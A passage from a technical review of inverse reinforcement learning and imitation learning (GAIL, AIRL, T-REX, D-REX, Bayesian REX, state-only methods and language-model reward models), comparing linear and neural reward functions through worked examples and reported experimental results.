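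The network was more useful for predicting probabilities. Under maximum-entropy learning, the average negative log-likelihood of the routes (lower is better) was 4.4 for the linear reward, 3.7 for the network, 26.7 for the sparse linear reward and 2.9 for the combination. The comparison also tests the rewards on the same roads at later dates. In a new city, corrections to individual segments would be useless, and the network's advantage might be larger.

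### Imitating without recovering a reward

Adversarial methods use a network reward and train it against the learner. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) presents maximum-entropy learning as a game. An outer loop looks for a reward under which the expert beats the learner by as much as possible, and an inner loop trains the learner to close the gap. Ho and Ermon's *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) alternates between small steps of each loop. A *discriminator* network estimates the probability D(s, a) that a state and action came from the learner, and the learner's reward is higher when D is lower.

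Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with two methods that use linear costs. FEM matches feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng do, and GTAL uses Syed and Schapire's game formulation. On simple tasks such as balancing a pole, both linear methods usually came close to the expert. On most of the simulated robots, GAIL did much better than either and almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a four-legged robot, FEM and GTAL did worse than choosing actions at random.

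All the methods trained the same type of policy network, so the policy class can't explain the difference. But GAIL also changes how the learner measures its distance from the expert, and the results for FEM and GTAL depend on their features. More importantly, the experiments measured how well each policy performed in the original environment, not whether any method had learned the right reward.

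The usual objection is that GAIL doesn't learn one. Let ρ(s, a) and ρ_E(s, a) be the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert. For a fixed learner, the best possible discriminator is

D(s, a) = ρ(s, a) / (ρ(s, a) + ρ_E(s, a)).

When the learner imitates the expert perfectly, ρ equals ρ_E and D is ½ for every state and action the expert uses. The reward is then constant there, and a constant reward makes all behaviour optimal. Before that point, the discriminator mostly identifies the learner's current mistakes, which is useful for training that learner but not for teaching a new agent what the expert wants. A more expressive discriminator doesn't help, because a constant D is optimal under GAIL's objective once the learner matches the expert.

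### AIRL's reply

Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) answered this objection with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Their discriminator estimates the probability that a choice came from the expert, and has a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)),

where π is the learner's policy and s′ is the next state. At perfect imitation D is again ½, but now this means that f = log π(a | s), which isn't constant. This is only the myopic reward from before, which records the expert's habits. AIRL therefore splits f into two networks:

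f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The term g(s) is the reward, and it depends only on the state. The other two terms absorb potential shaping. Suppose the true reward also depends only on the state and transitions are deterministic. The expert's choices then satisfy log π(a | s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), so at perfect imitation

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Collecting the terms in s′ on one side shows that γ(h(s′) − V(s′)) depends only on s, so h − V is the same for all states that can follow s. Two states are linked if some state can lead to both, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. If all states are linked, h − V is a constant k everywhere and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)k, so AIRL has recovered the reward up to a constant.

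The walk home doesn't meet this last condition, even if the park gate is always open. The office leads to the park, the canal and the road, so these three are linked. But no state leads to both a route and home, and none leads to the office. AIRL would therefore recover the differences in reward between the three routes but leave the rewards of the office and home undetermined. Any reward over states has the same ambiguity here. Random transitions cause a different problem. The log-probability of an action then depends on the average of V over the possible next states, but h(s′) uses only the state that occurred.

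Fu and colleagues tested the idea by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged robot and retraining it with the learned reward. The robot learned to move again with the reward from the state-only version of AIRL, but not with the reward from a version that also depended on actions. This result supports the state-only design, but the task suits that design. g(s) can't represent a true reward that depends on actions, such as the charge for setting off towards the canal, however large the network is.

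### Estimating the policy first

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) introduces GenPQR, which accepts that behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward and asks the user to supply the missing information. The user chooses a reference policy μ and states what the average reward under μ is in each state, g(s). Fixing the reward of an anchor action is a special case. The method then works in three steps:

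1. Estimate log π(a | s), the log-probability of each action, with any classifier.
2. Estimate the action values of the reference policy by regression, using log π(a | s) − g(s) as the reward:
 Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γE[Σ_b μ(b | s′)Q(s′, b)].
3. Return r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b | s)Q(s, b) + g(s).

In the walk home, if the user assumes that the available actions in every state have an average reward of zero, GenPQR returns 1.02 for heading to the park, 0.39 for the canal and −1.41 for the road. If the user instead assumes that heading to the road has zero reward, as does the only action in each other state, it returns the earlier values of 2.43, 1.8 and 0. The differences between routes are the same, but the reliability of each answer depends on the user's assumption.

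The classifier and the regression can use linear functions, trees or networks, and the learner never has to solve the forward problem for each candidate reward. The error bound adds the error in Q to the error in log π, and the second term grows with 1/(1 − γ). Both errors matter more when the expert rarely takes the actions that the reference policy uses. An almost deterministic expert is also difficult, because log π is hard to estimate for actions it rarely takes.

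An earlier method, DeepPQR, works similarly but requires an anchor action and learns that action's values only from the times the expert took it. The GenPQR experiments compare the two methods, using the same estimated policy for both, in a simulated environment with five actions where the anchor's reward really is zero. With 200 demonstrations and a rare anchor, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 demonstrations and a more common anchor, the errors were closer, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. With 40 actions, which made the anchor much rarer, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

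Another comparison, with 1,000 demonstrations, shows how little a good policy reveals about the reward. These four rewards all use the same AIRL training run, so they share one estimated policy and predict the expert's actions equally well:

| Reward | Mean squared error | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| GenPQR | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| DeepPQR | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| AIRL's state-only reward | 2.17 | −0.01 |
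| Log-probability of the action | 3.40 | 0.37 |

AIRL's poor result is expected from its theory, since the true reward here depends on the action. GenPQR and DeepPQR also had a correct normalisation, which AIRL didn't use. None of the inverse methods used a linear reward, so the experiment compares ways of resolving the ambiguity, not reward classes.

The main practical difficulty is knowing a correct normalisation. A final experiment estimates it from a second dataset that records states and noisy reward measurements but not actions. With 20 actions and 5,000 such recordings, the error fell to 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the true anchor and 2.25 for DeepPQR.

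## T-REX and other methods that learn from rankings

A learner that assumes its demonstrator is nearly optimal looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's mistakes are good choices, and a policy trained on that reward tends to repeat them. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) drop this assumption in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, T-REX, takes demonstrations that may all be poor, ranked from worst to best. It trains a reward function to assign higher reward to higher-ranked demonstrations, and a policy that maximises this reward may outperform all of them.

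Suppose a robot can run at any speed up to 5, and its true reward is its speed. Someone demonstrates speeds of 1, 2 and 3. If a learner with the linear reward w·speed assumes that 3 is optimal, w must be at least zero (3 is no worse than 1) and at most zero (3 is no worse than 5), so w = 0. A neural network could make 3 optimal with a reward that peaks there, but the robot would then run at 3. If the learner is instead given only the ranking, that 3 is better than 2 and 2 is better than 1, any positive w fits, and the robot runs at 5. In this example, the ranking lets the learner beat its demonstrator with a linear reward.

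### From a ranking to a policy

T-REX works as follows:

1. Someone ranks a set of state-only demonstrations, which show the states visited but not the actions.
2. The learner cuts short clips from the demonstrations and pairs clips from worse demonstrations with clips from better ones.
3. A neural network assigns a reward to each state in a clip, and the learner adds these up.
4. Training adjusts the network so that the clip from the better demonstration gets the higher total.
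5. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the finished reward.

Step 4 uses the Bradley-Terry formula. If Ĝ(τ) is the total of the network's rewards over clip τ, and τⱼ comes from a better demonstration than τᵢ, the loss for the pair is

−log [ exp(Ĝ(τⱼ)) / (exp(Ĝ(τᵢ)) + exp(Ĝ(τⱼ))) ].

In the coat and heating example, suppose the better clip visits 10 and then 01, and the worse clip visits 00 and then 11. An untrained network gives 00, 10, 01 and 11 the rewards 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The better clip's total reward is 0.3 and the worse clip's is 0.7, so the predicted probability that the better clip wins is 1/(1 + exp(0.4)) = 0.40, and the loss is 0.91. Training reduces the loss by raising the rewards of 10 and 01 and lowering those of 00 and 11. If each changes by 0.3, the totals become 0.9 and 0.1, the probability rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37.

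A linear reward can't learn anything from this pair. Each clip has the coat on once and the heating on once, so the two totals are equal for every choice of weights. The predicted probability stays at 0.5 and the loss at 0.69.

Learning the reward is now a classification problem, so the learner never has to solve the forward problem or have access to the environment. This also holds for a linear reward.

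Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs, too few to train a large network. Cutting the demonstrations into clips produces thousands of pairs, but each clip inherits the rank of its demonstration, so a dull moment from a good game counts as better than an exciting moment from a bad one. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues also made sure that the clip from the better game never started earlier than the other clip. This improved the results, partly, they suggest, because it encourages rewards that increase as the game progresses. That assumption is sensible for games, but the designers added it to the information in the ranking.

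Comparisons can also resolve some of the ambiguity that plain demonstrations leave. Potential shaping changes a clip's total reward by an amount that depends on its first and last states, so it can change which of two clips has the higher total. If people compared single-state clips, and their choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, unlimited comparisons would determine every difference in reward between states. T-REX gets less information because the ranking covers only whole demonstrations. Since the clips in a pair have equal length, adding a constant to the reward of every state never changes the loss. That constant matters in a game that ends when the player dies, because it affects whether staying alive increases the total reward.

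### Three robots and eight games

The first tests used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, whose task is to run forward as fast as possible without falling. Brown and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward, saved copies of it during training, and recorded a demonstration from each copy. They gave T-REX only the worst demonstrations, ranked by true return, in eight sets of varying quality.

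In seven of the eight sets, the T-REX policy travelled further than the best demonstration. With the poorest HalfCheetah set, it covered a distance of 46.9, compared with 12.5 for the best demonstration and 199 for a policy trained on the true reward. The exception was the better of the two Ant sets, where it covered 7.3 and the best demonstration 54.6. (The policies also received a hand-written penalty for effort.)

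The Atari tests used twelve demonstrations per game. The reward network received the last four frames of the screen, with the score and the number of lives hidden. The table below compares T-REX with GAIL and with *behavioural cloning from observation* (BCO), which infers the missing actions and copies them. The last column, from the D-REX paper, gives results for policies that Brown and colleagues trained on a constant reward of 1 per time step.

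| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 568 | 355.5 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 | 0.3 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 | −21 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 | 0 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
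| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 88 | 370.2 | 624 |

T-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and more than twice as high in four of them. These results are from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

The method also tolerates some mistakes in the ranking. On Hopper, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring demonstrations at random and found that T-REX still worked with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. They then had online workers compare videos of the Atari demonstrations, with six votes per pair. The majority vote matched the true order for 59% to 88% of the labelled pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. On Enduro, which had the least accurate labels, T-REX's score fell to almost zero.

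No one has to judge the demonstrations to rank them. Ordering the robot demonstrations by when the learning policy produced them gave similar results in most cases.

When trained on demonstrations from human beginners, T-REX beat the best demonstration in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball but not in Ms Pacman or Montezuma's Revenge. Like Hero, the last two games involve navigating a maze while balancing several objectives.

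### High scores from inaccurate rewards

T-REX can score well without having recovered the reward, so Brown and colleagues separately compared the returns predicted by the learned reward with the true returns, including for play much better than any demonstration. The two agreed well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but less well in Pong, Hero and Q*bert.

Q*bert had the largest improvement, from 800 to 32,345.8. The policy had learned to score points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. With the online workers' labels, about a quarter of which were wrong, the score was even higher, at 66,082. It seems more likely that any reward that keeps the agent playing can lead it to this trick than that a less accurate ranking produced a more accurate reward.

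The constant reward supports this explanation. It contains no information about Q*bert, yet an agent trained on it scored 17,073.8 points. As noted earlier, a constant reward makes all behaviour equally good when episodes never end, but in a game that ends when the player dies, a positive one favours survival. Agents trained on the constant reward beat the best demonstration given to T-REX in five of the seven games where a comparison is possible, although only narrowly in Pong and Space Invaders. Every reward class discussed here contains the constant rewards, provided the linear class includes a constant feature, so beating the demonstrations in those five games requires neither a neural network nor rankings.

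T-REX learned more than this, since it outscored the constant reward in six of the seven games. In Enduro and Seaquest, an agent can survive for a long time by doing nothing, so survival alone earns almost no points. But part of T-REX's success elsewhere may come from passing each state's reward through a *sigmoid*, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, before reinforcement learning. Every reward is then positive, so staying alive always adds reward. Like the earlier change from x to x², the sigmoid keeps the order of individual states but not the order of sums. The policy therefore maximises a somewhat different reward from the one that fitted the ranking.

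In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. Such games happened to improve on the demonstrations, which lost by at least six points. In Hero, the policy scored zero, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235. Brown and colleagues think the likely reasons are poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game. The network could represent a wide range of rewards, but twelve ranked games were not enough to identify a useful one.

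### What else changed besides the reward class

According to Brown and colleagues, earlier methods for inverse reinforcement learning from preferences considered only rewards that were linear in hand-crafted features, and nobody had applied them to tasks as large as Atari. T-REX simultaneously replaced the weighted sum with a network, the hand-crafted features with raw images, and the small tasks with large ones. The experiments include no linear version of T-REX, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from the network.

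T-REX builds on work by Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained reward networks from comparisons. Their agents learned to play Atari games from thousands of comparisons that people made while the policy was training. T-REX differs mainly in its data, since it needs only one ranking, made in advance.

The comparison with GAIL is even less informative about linearity, because GAIL also uses networks. The two methods differ in their objectives and their data. GAIL tries to match the demonstrator, so poor demonstrations limit it even when it works perfectly. Unlike T-REX, it received the demonstrators' actions but no rankings. For Atari, it trained on ten episodes played by the policy that produced the best T-REX demonstration. Even so, it did worse than the average demonstration in seven of the eight games. The limit on imitation can't explain scores that low, but GAIL-type methods are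 known to be hard to train on Atari.

A small experiment in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to isolating the effect of rankings. It compared standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a nearly optimal demonstrator, with a method that learns from rankings. The experiment used 100 random 6-by-6 grids, with four yes-or-no features and a true reward linear in those features. Both methods used linear rewards on the same features. The table gives the average regret.

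| Method | Data | 5 demonstrations | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Optimal | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Standard | Poor | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.158 |
| Ranking-based | Poor, ranked | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 |

The standard method did badly with poor demonstrations, however many it had. Using a ranking of those demonstrations reduced the regret almost to zero, and with ten or so demonstrations or more, the result was about as good as with optimal ones. Learning from rankings required a different behavioural model, but the reward class stayed the same. A linear reward with the right features can therefore do what T-REX is best known for, which is to outperform the demonstrator. The experiment did not test what happens when the features are wrong, because the true reward was always in the class.

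### D-REX: rankings from added noise

Ranking demonstrations takes effort, and many existing recordings have no ranking. D-REX creates one automatically:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions.
2. Make worse versions of this clone by replacing some of its actions with random ones. At noise level ε, each action is random with probability ε.
3. Record several runs at each noise level, and rank the runs with less noise above those with more.
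4. Apply T-REX to this ranking.

The method assumes that more noise means worse performance, which requires the clone to be clearly better than random. Brown and colleagues support this with a simplified calculation. If the clone picks the best action with probability β, and there are many possible actions, a run of T steps contains about T(1 − β(1 − ε)) mistakes. With T = 1,000 and β = 0.6, there are about 400 mistakes without noise, 700 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1. The calculation treats each step as independent and counts all mistakes equally. In the experiments, returns fell fairly steadily as the noise increased.

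Noise also helps identify relevant features. A feature that becomes more common as the noise increases is probably bad, and one that stays equally common probably doesn't matter. This reasoning works for a feature that affects the reward on its own, but not always for features that interact. In the coat and heating example, the expert and a random policy have the same feature expectations, so adding noise doesn't change them. A linear learner would treat both features as irrelevant, while a network could learn from the increase in visits to 00 and 11.

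D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In HalfCheetah, its return was 972.9 after a single demonstration with a return of 187.7. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. GAIL did better than D-REX on Pong and Hopper. The cloning step in D-REX requires the demonstrator's actions, so D-REX, unlike T-REX, doesn't work with state-only data.

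### How much ambiguity a ranking removes

The D-REX paper also contains theory, including the condition for beating a demonstrator discussed earlier. It assumes that the reward is linear in some features, which may be learned. Let Φ(τ) be the discounted total of each feature along trajectory τ. If τⱼ ranks above τᵢ, the weights must satisfy

w·(Φ(τⱼ) − Φ(τᵢ)) > 0.

Each comparison therefore cuts the set of allowed weights with a plane through the origin and keeps one side. Brown and colleagues define the *ambiguity* as the volume of the remaining weights, with the length of w limited to 1. They prove that a full ranking of all policies never leaves more ambiguity than knowing only which policy is best, since the ranking includes every comparison with the best policy and adds comparisons among the others. In the walk home example, a full ranking would also compare the canal with the road.

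They also calculate how many comparisons are enough. To remove x% of the ambiguity, it suffices to have

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random cuts. One cut removes 50%, and removing 99% takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6, so seven cuts are enough. Ten remove 99.9%.

These numbers are too optimistic, because the proof assumes that every cut removes half of what is left. The first cut does, but as the allowed region shrinks, a random cut becomes more likely to miss it. With two features, the allowed weights form a slice of a disc, and k cuts in random directions leave an average of 1/(k + 1) of the disc. Seven cuts therefore leave an eighth of it on average, and reaching 1% takes 99.

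With more features, the first few cuts come closer to halving the region, but removing 99% of the volume narrows down the weights less. With 64 features and seven comparisons, for example, the difference vectors span at most seven dimensions, so the weights can change in at least 57 dimensions without affecting any of the comparisons. The comparisons may therefore remove 99% of the volume and still provide very little information about most of the weights.

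Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a learner can't sample random comparisons on the true reward in practice, so they generate comparisons by adding noise to a cloned policy. These comparisons aren't random, though, because they all contrast the same policy with worse versions of itself. The theory also applies to weights on fixed features, whereas D-REX trains the whole network.

### Bayesian REX: linear weights on learned features

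Bayesian REX, the ranking-based method from the grid experiment, makes the features fixed again. For Atari, it first trains a network to summarise each state in 64 numbers. The training combines the T-REX loss with four other tasks:

- work out which action the player took between two states;
- predict the next state;
- estimate how much time separates two states;
- reconstruct the screen.

It then freezes the network and learns only the weights of a linear reward, R(s) = w·φ(s), from the ranked demonstrations.

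Freezing the features lets the learner find a distribution of rewards that fit the ranking, instead of a single one. A demonstration's total reward is w·Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) is now the undiscounted sum of its features. The learner calculates Φ(τ) once per demonstration, and testing a new w then takes only a few multiplications. Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 samples of w in about five minutes on a laptop. In standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a single sample for an Atari game would take more than ten hours, because the learner has to train a policy for each candidate reward. The learner can also estimate a policy's feature expectations once and use them to calculate its expected return under every sampled reward.

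Bayesian REX and T-REX used the same ranked demonstrations, so comparing their results is close to comparing a linear reward with a network. Brown and colleagues trained one policy on the average of the sampled rewards and another on the most probable reward. The table shows the better of the two scores for each of three ways of learning the features.

| Game | T-REX (whole network) | Linear, all tasks | Linear, ranking task only | Linear, no ranking task |
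|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,335.7 | 5,870.3 | 4,275.7 | 180.4 |
| Breakout | 221.3 | 393.1 | 409.5 | 367.4 |
| Enduro | 586.8 | 487.7 | 479.3 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 747.3 | 734.7 | 675.3 | 683.3 |
| Space Invaders | 1,032.5 | 1,118.8 | 1,482.0 | 396.2 |

With features from all the tasks, the linear reward beat T-REX in three of the five games and the best demonstration in all five. A weighted sum of features can therefore be enough for these games. But the ranking had already shaped these features, whereas in the classical setting a designer fixes them beforehand.

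The last column is closer to that situation because its features come only from the general tasks. The linear reward still did well in Breakout and beat the best demonstration in Seaquest, but it failed in Beam Rider and Enduro. All three linear columns use the same form of reward, so the failures come from the features.

The comparison between T-REX and the linear rewards is less controlled. The main version of Bayesian REX uses the players' actions to learn its features, while T-REX doesn't use them at all. The networks also differ, and Bayesian REX trains the policy on its reward without applying a sigmoid, because this worked better. Any of these differences could explain the higher scores in Beam Rider and Breakout.

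### Linear output layers in language-model reward models

The same structure is now standard in training language models. A reward model scores responses to prompts, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design as a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the model's internal summary of the prompt and response into a single number. The loss is again Bradley-Terry, applied to pairs of responses, but the model usually scores each whole response once instead of adding up rewards over states. If training updates only the linear layer, the reward is linear in fixed features. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, point out that fitting this layer is then logistic regression, a convex problem. They show that training on one pair affects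 the score of a new response only through how similar its features are to those of the pair. A reward trained this way can therefore generalise well to a paraphrase of a training response if the language model already represents the two similarly.

Freezing the features can make the learned reward less accurate, depending on the training data. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) put a linear layer on a frozen model that reads both text and images. They trained it to prefer real image captions to copies with one detail changed, such as a blue fence instead of a red one. On this data, training only the linear layer worked as well as training the whole model. On a curated set of preference pairs, training the whole model was 11 percentage points more accurate. Taking the features from a middle layer instead of the last one added 5.8 points. Two linear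 layers trained on separate halves of the altered captions had similar benchmark scores but differed by 6.4 points in how well they judged hallucinations. The comparisons therefore affected the learned reward even when the features and the reward class were the same.

Other experiments keep the linear layer's input trainable and make the output layers non-linear. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured 71.2% accuracy with one linear layer and 76.5% with two layers separated by a non-linear function. Two layers without that function still compute a weighted sum, and they reached 71.7%, so nearly all of the gain came from the non-linearity. But four layers with the same function reached only 69.1%, which is worse than the single linear layer. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), the gap was much smaller, with an average of 64.0% for the linear version and 64.8% for the best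 non-linear one. When the features can adapt during training, a linear output layer evidently lowers accuracy only slightly in some systems and by several points in others.

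## Learning from observation without actions

T-REX learns from recordings that show states but not actions. For a robot, the states might be joint angles or camera images, and the actions might be the torques at its joints. Learning from states alone is called *learning from observation*, *imitation from observation* or *state-only imitation learning*. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* that its main appeal is the ability to learn from online videos, which show people performing a wide variety of tasks but not the muscle commands they use.

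A linear reward can be used with state-only data. The feature expectations that Abbeel and Ng match are totals of φ(s) over the states the expert visits, so a learner can estimate them without seeing any actions. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) use a modern version of this idea in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, where they write the return as a weighted sum of successor features and train a policy to match the expert's. A network reward can also be used with data that includes actions, as in GAIL, whose discriminator takes both states and actions as input.

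Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) sort the field's methods into four families in their survey *Learning from Observation*. Some train a policy by supervised learning, some treat demonstrated states as goals to reach, some derive a reward from the demonstrations using a hand-designed rule, and some match the expert's distribution of states or transitions. To judge the effect of linearity, we also need to know whether a method produces a reward and whether that reward is still useful after training.

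### Inferring the missing actions

*Behavioural cloning from observation* (BCO), one of the methods that Brown and colleagues compared with T-REX, produces only a policy. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, describe the steps:

1. The learner acts at random in its environment and records each state, action and next state.
2. It trains an *inverse dynamics model*, which predicts the action from the states before and after it.
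3. It applies this model to the demonstrations and labels each transition with the most likely action.
4. It trains a policy to copy these actions.
5. If more practice is allowed, it runs the policy, improves the model with the new data and repeats.

BCO has no reward function, so the linear-reward assumption doesn't apply to it. Its policy on a pole-balancing task was linear and performed as well as the expert, but a linear policy is not the same as a linear reward. BCO also has no way to try to outperform its demonstrator. Brown and colleagues found that it usually failed to beat even the average demonstration on the simulated robots used to test T-REX.

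With good demonstrations, BCO did about as well on several tasks as methods that are given the actions. GAIL and FEM needed at least 40 times as much practice to match it. FEM, which uses a linear cost, did poorly on a reaching task and on the four-legged Ant robot. Torabi and colleagues suggest that the rewards there may be too complex for a linear function to approximate, but they didn't test this by giving FEM better features.

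BCO's labels can be wrong when more than one action leads to the same state. Suppose the walker heads for the park every evening, but the gate is shut on 10% of evenings and the recordings then show her on the road. A learner that has practised by choosing routes at random will have reached the road mostly by heading there, so it labels her road evenings "head for the road". The cloned policy then heads for the road 10% of the time, which lowers its value from 1.53 to about 1.29. Further practice doesn't fix this, since the clone reaches the road by heading there on 10% of evenings and because of the gate on 9%, so the wrong label remains more likely.

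### Matching state transitions

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, adapt GAIL by showing its discriminator pairs of consecutive states instead of states and actions. Their method, GAIfO, solves

min over π, max over D of E_π[log D(s, s′)] + E_{π_E}[log(1 − D(s, s′))],

where D(s, s′) is the estimated probability that a transition came from the learner. The learner's reward is −log D(s, s′), which is highest for transitions that look like the expert's.

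This reward can be any function of two consecutive states that the network can represent. However, the method aims only to match the expert, and once the learner does so, the reward becomes constant on the expert's transitions, as with GAIL. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proposes a newer reward on transitions, which the learner also has to re-estimate as its policy improves.

GAIfO avoids BCO's mistake in the walk home. The learner must head for the park every evening to reach it on 90% of them, so only the walker's own policy matches her transitions.

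The discriminator needs transitions as input because states alone can leave the direction of movement unclear. In an example from Torabi and colleagues, two agents move around a ring at the same speed, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. They spend equal time in every position, so no reward on single states can favour one over the other, even if the reward is a deep network. A linear reward on transitions can do so with a single feature that is 1 for a clockwise step and −1 for an anticlockwise step, so the limitation in this case comes from the reward's input rather than from linearity.

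### How much the actions are worth

In their own experiments, Torabi and colleagues found that GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL, which is also given the expert's actions. BCO did well at balancing a double pendulum but poorly on tasks where early errors compound, such as hopping and walking. Given only video, GAIfO did worse than the expert but about as well as a policy trained on the true reward with the same images, so the limit may have been the images rather than the missing reward.

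Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, found a much larger gap. The table gives average returns, with their state-only method, IDDM, in the last column.

| Task | Expert | GAIL (sees actions) | GAIfO | BCO | IDDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Double pendulum | 9,319 | 9,175 | 4,241 | 80 | 9,360 |
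| Hopper | 3,646 | 3,250 | 1,021 | 1,266 | 3,301 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,989 | 6,279 | 3,955 | 4,557 | 5,699 |
| Ant | 5,747 | 5,509 | −1,415 | 563 | 2,800 |

The two papers report different results on Hopper. GAIfO matched GAIL in the first but earned less than a third as much in the second. The difference may come from the implementation, because the papers used different algorithms to train the policy and the second ran GAIfO only as a baseline.

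Yang, Ma and colleagues also prove what separates the two objectives. If the learner and the expert have the same dynamics, then

mismatch in (s, a) = mismatch in (s, s′) + mismatch in a given (s, s′),

where each mismatch is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A learner that sees actions can minimise the left side, while GAIfO minimises only the first term on the right. The last term is zero if only one action can produce each transition. To test this, they gave an agent on a grid several ways to make the same move, such as walking and jumping. GAIL and GAIfO earned the same return when there was one way to make each move, and the gap grew as they added more.

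IDDM reduces an upper bound on the last term by encouraging varied actions and states. It can't determine whether the expert walked or jumped, because the recordings don't contain that information.

The last term doesn't always matter for performance. If the true reward depends only on states, two policies with the same transition frequencies earn the same return, even if their actions differ. So GAIfO's low scores must come from failing to match the transitions or from a part of the reward that depends on actions. Both explanations are possible, because the scores for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant include a standard penalty for effort.

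According to a survey by Burnwal and colleagues, many newer methods build on GAIfO. Some reuse old experience so that the learner needs less practice, and one replaces the discriminator with a diffusion model to make training more stable. Burnwal and colleagues also warn that most studies measure only the return. A learner can earn the same return as the expert by behaving differently, so an equal return doesn't show that it has imitated the expert, let alone recovered the expert's reward.

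### Rewarding closeness to the demonstrator's frames

Another approach rewards the learner for looking like the demonstrator at each moment. *Time-contrastive networks* (TCN) first train a network e to turn each video frame into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Training moves frames from nearby moments closer together and frames from distant moments further apart. The reward at time t is then minus the distance between the learner's embedding and the demonstrator's, for example

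r_t(s) = −‖e(s) − e(d_t)‖²,

where d_t is the demonstrator's frame at time t.

This is a set-point reward, like the one for temperature, except that the set point moves as the video plays. The embedding can be highly non-linear in the image, but the rest of the formula is fixed. Expanding the square gives 2e(d_t)·e(s) − ‖e(s)‖² plus a constant, which is linear in the embedding and its squared length. The weights come directly from the demonstration, so the learner does not infer which differences between frames matter to the demonstrator. Torabi and colleagues therefore classify such rewards as manually designed.

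A learner can't exceed its demonstrator under this reward. Suppose the demonstrator runs at 3 metres per second and the learner could run at 5. After ten seconds at full speed, the learner would be 20 metres ahead of the demonstrator's position in the matching frame and would lose reward. To get the maximum reward, zero, it must copy the demonstrator exactly and at the same pace. Matching the timing can also make easy tasks hard. To balance a double pendulum, a learner only has to keep it upright, but TCN also rewards swaying in time with the demonstrator. TCN performed poorly on this task and on Hopper in the GAIfO experiments, and Torabi and colleagues suspect that the timing requirement is the cause.

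Other methods drop the frame-by-frame timing. Burnwal and colleagues describe one that rewards the dot product between the learner's embedding and the embedding of a checkpoint in the video. For a fixed checkpoint, this reward is linear in learned features. It still rewards the learner for reaching places the demonstrator reached, and Brown and colleagues note that the method can't outperform its demonstrations.

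### Learning progress from the order of frames

*Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) uses the order of the frames within each video, so nobody has to rank the videos. It assumes that the demonstrations are optimal and always move closer to the goal, which means a later frame shows more progress than an earlier one. A network u(s) learns to predict which of two frames came later. The training uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as in T-REX, but compares single frames from one video instead of clips from different demonstrations.

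The order of frames alone can require a non-linear function. Suppose a robot lifts a cup, moves it to the right and puts it down. Let x be 1 when the cup is on the right and h be 1 when it is in the air, with each 0 otherwise. The four frames, written as (x, h), are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). For a linear u, the first step requires a positive weight on h and the last step requires a negative one, so no linear function puts the frames in order. But

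u = h + 3x − 2xh

gives them the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The data are the same in both cases, so linearity alone causes the failure, and adding xh as a feature would fix it.

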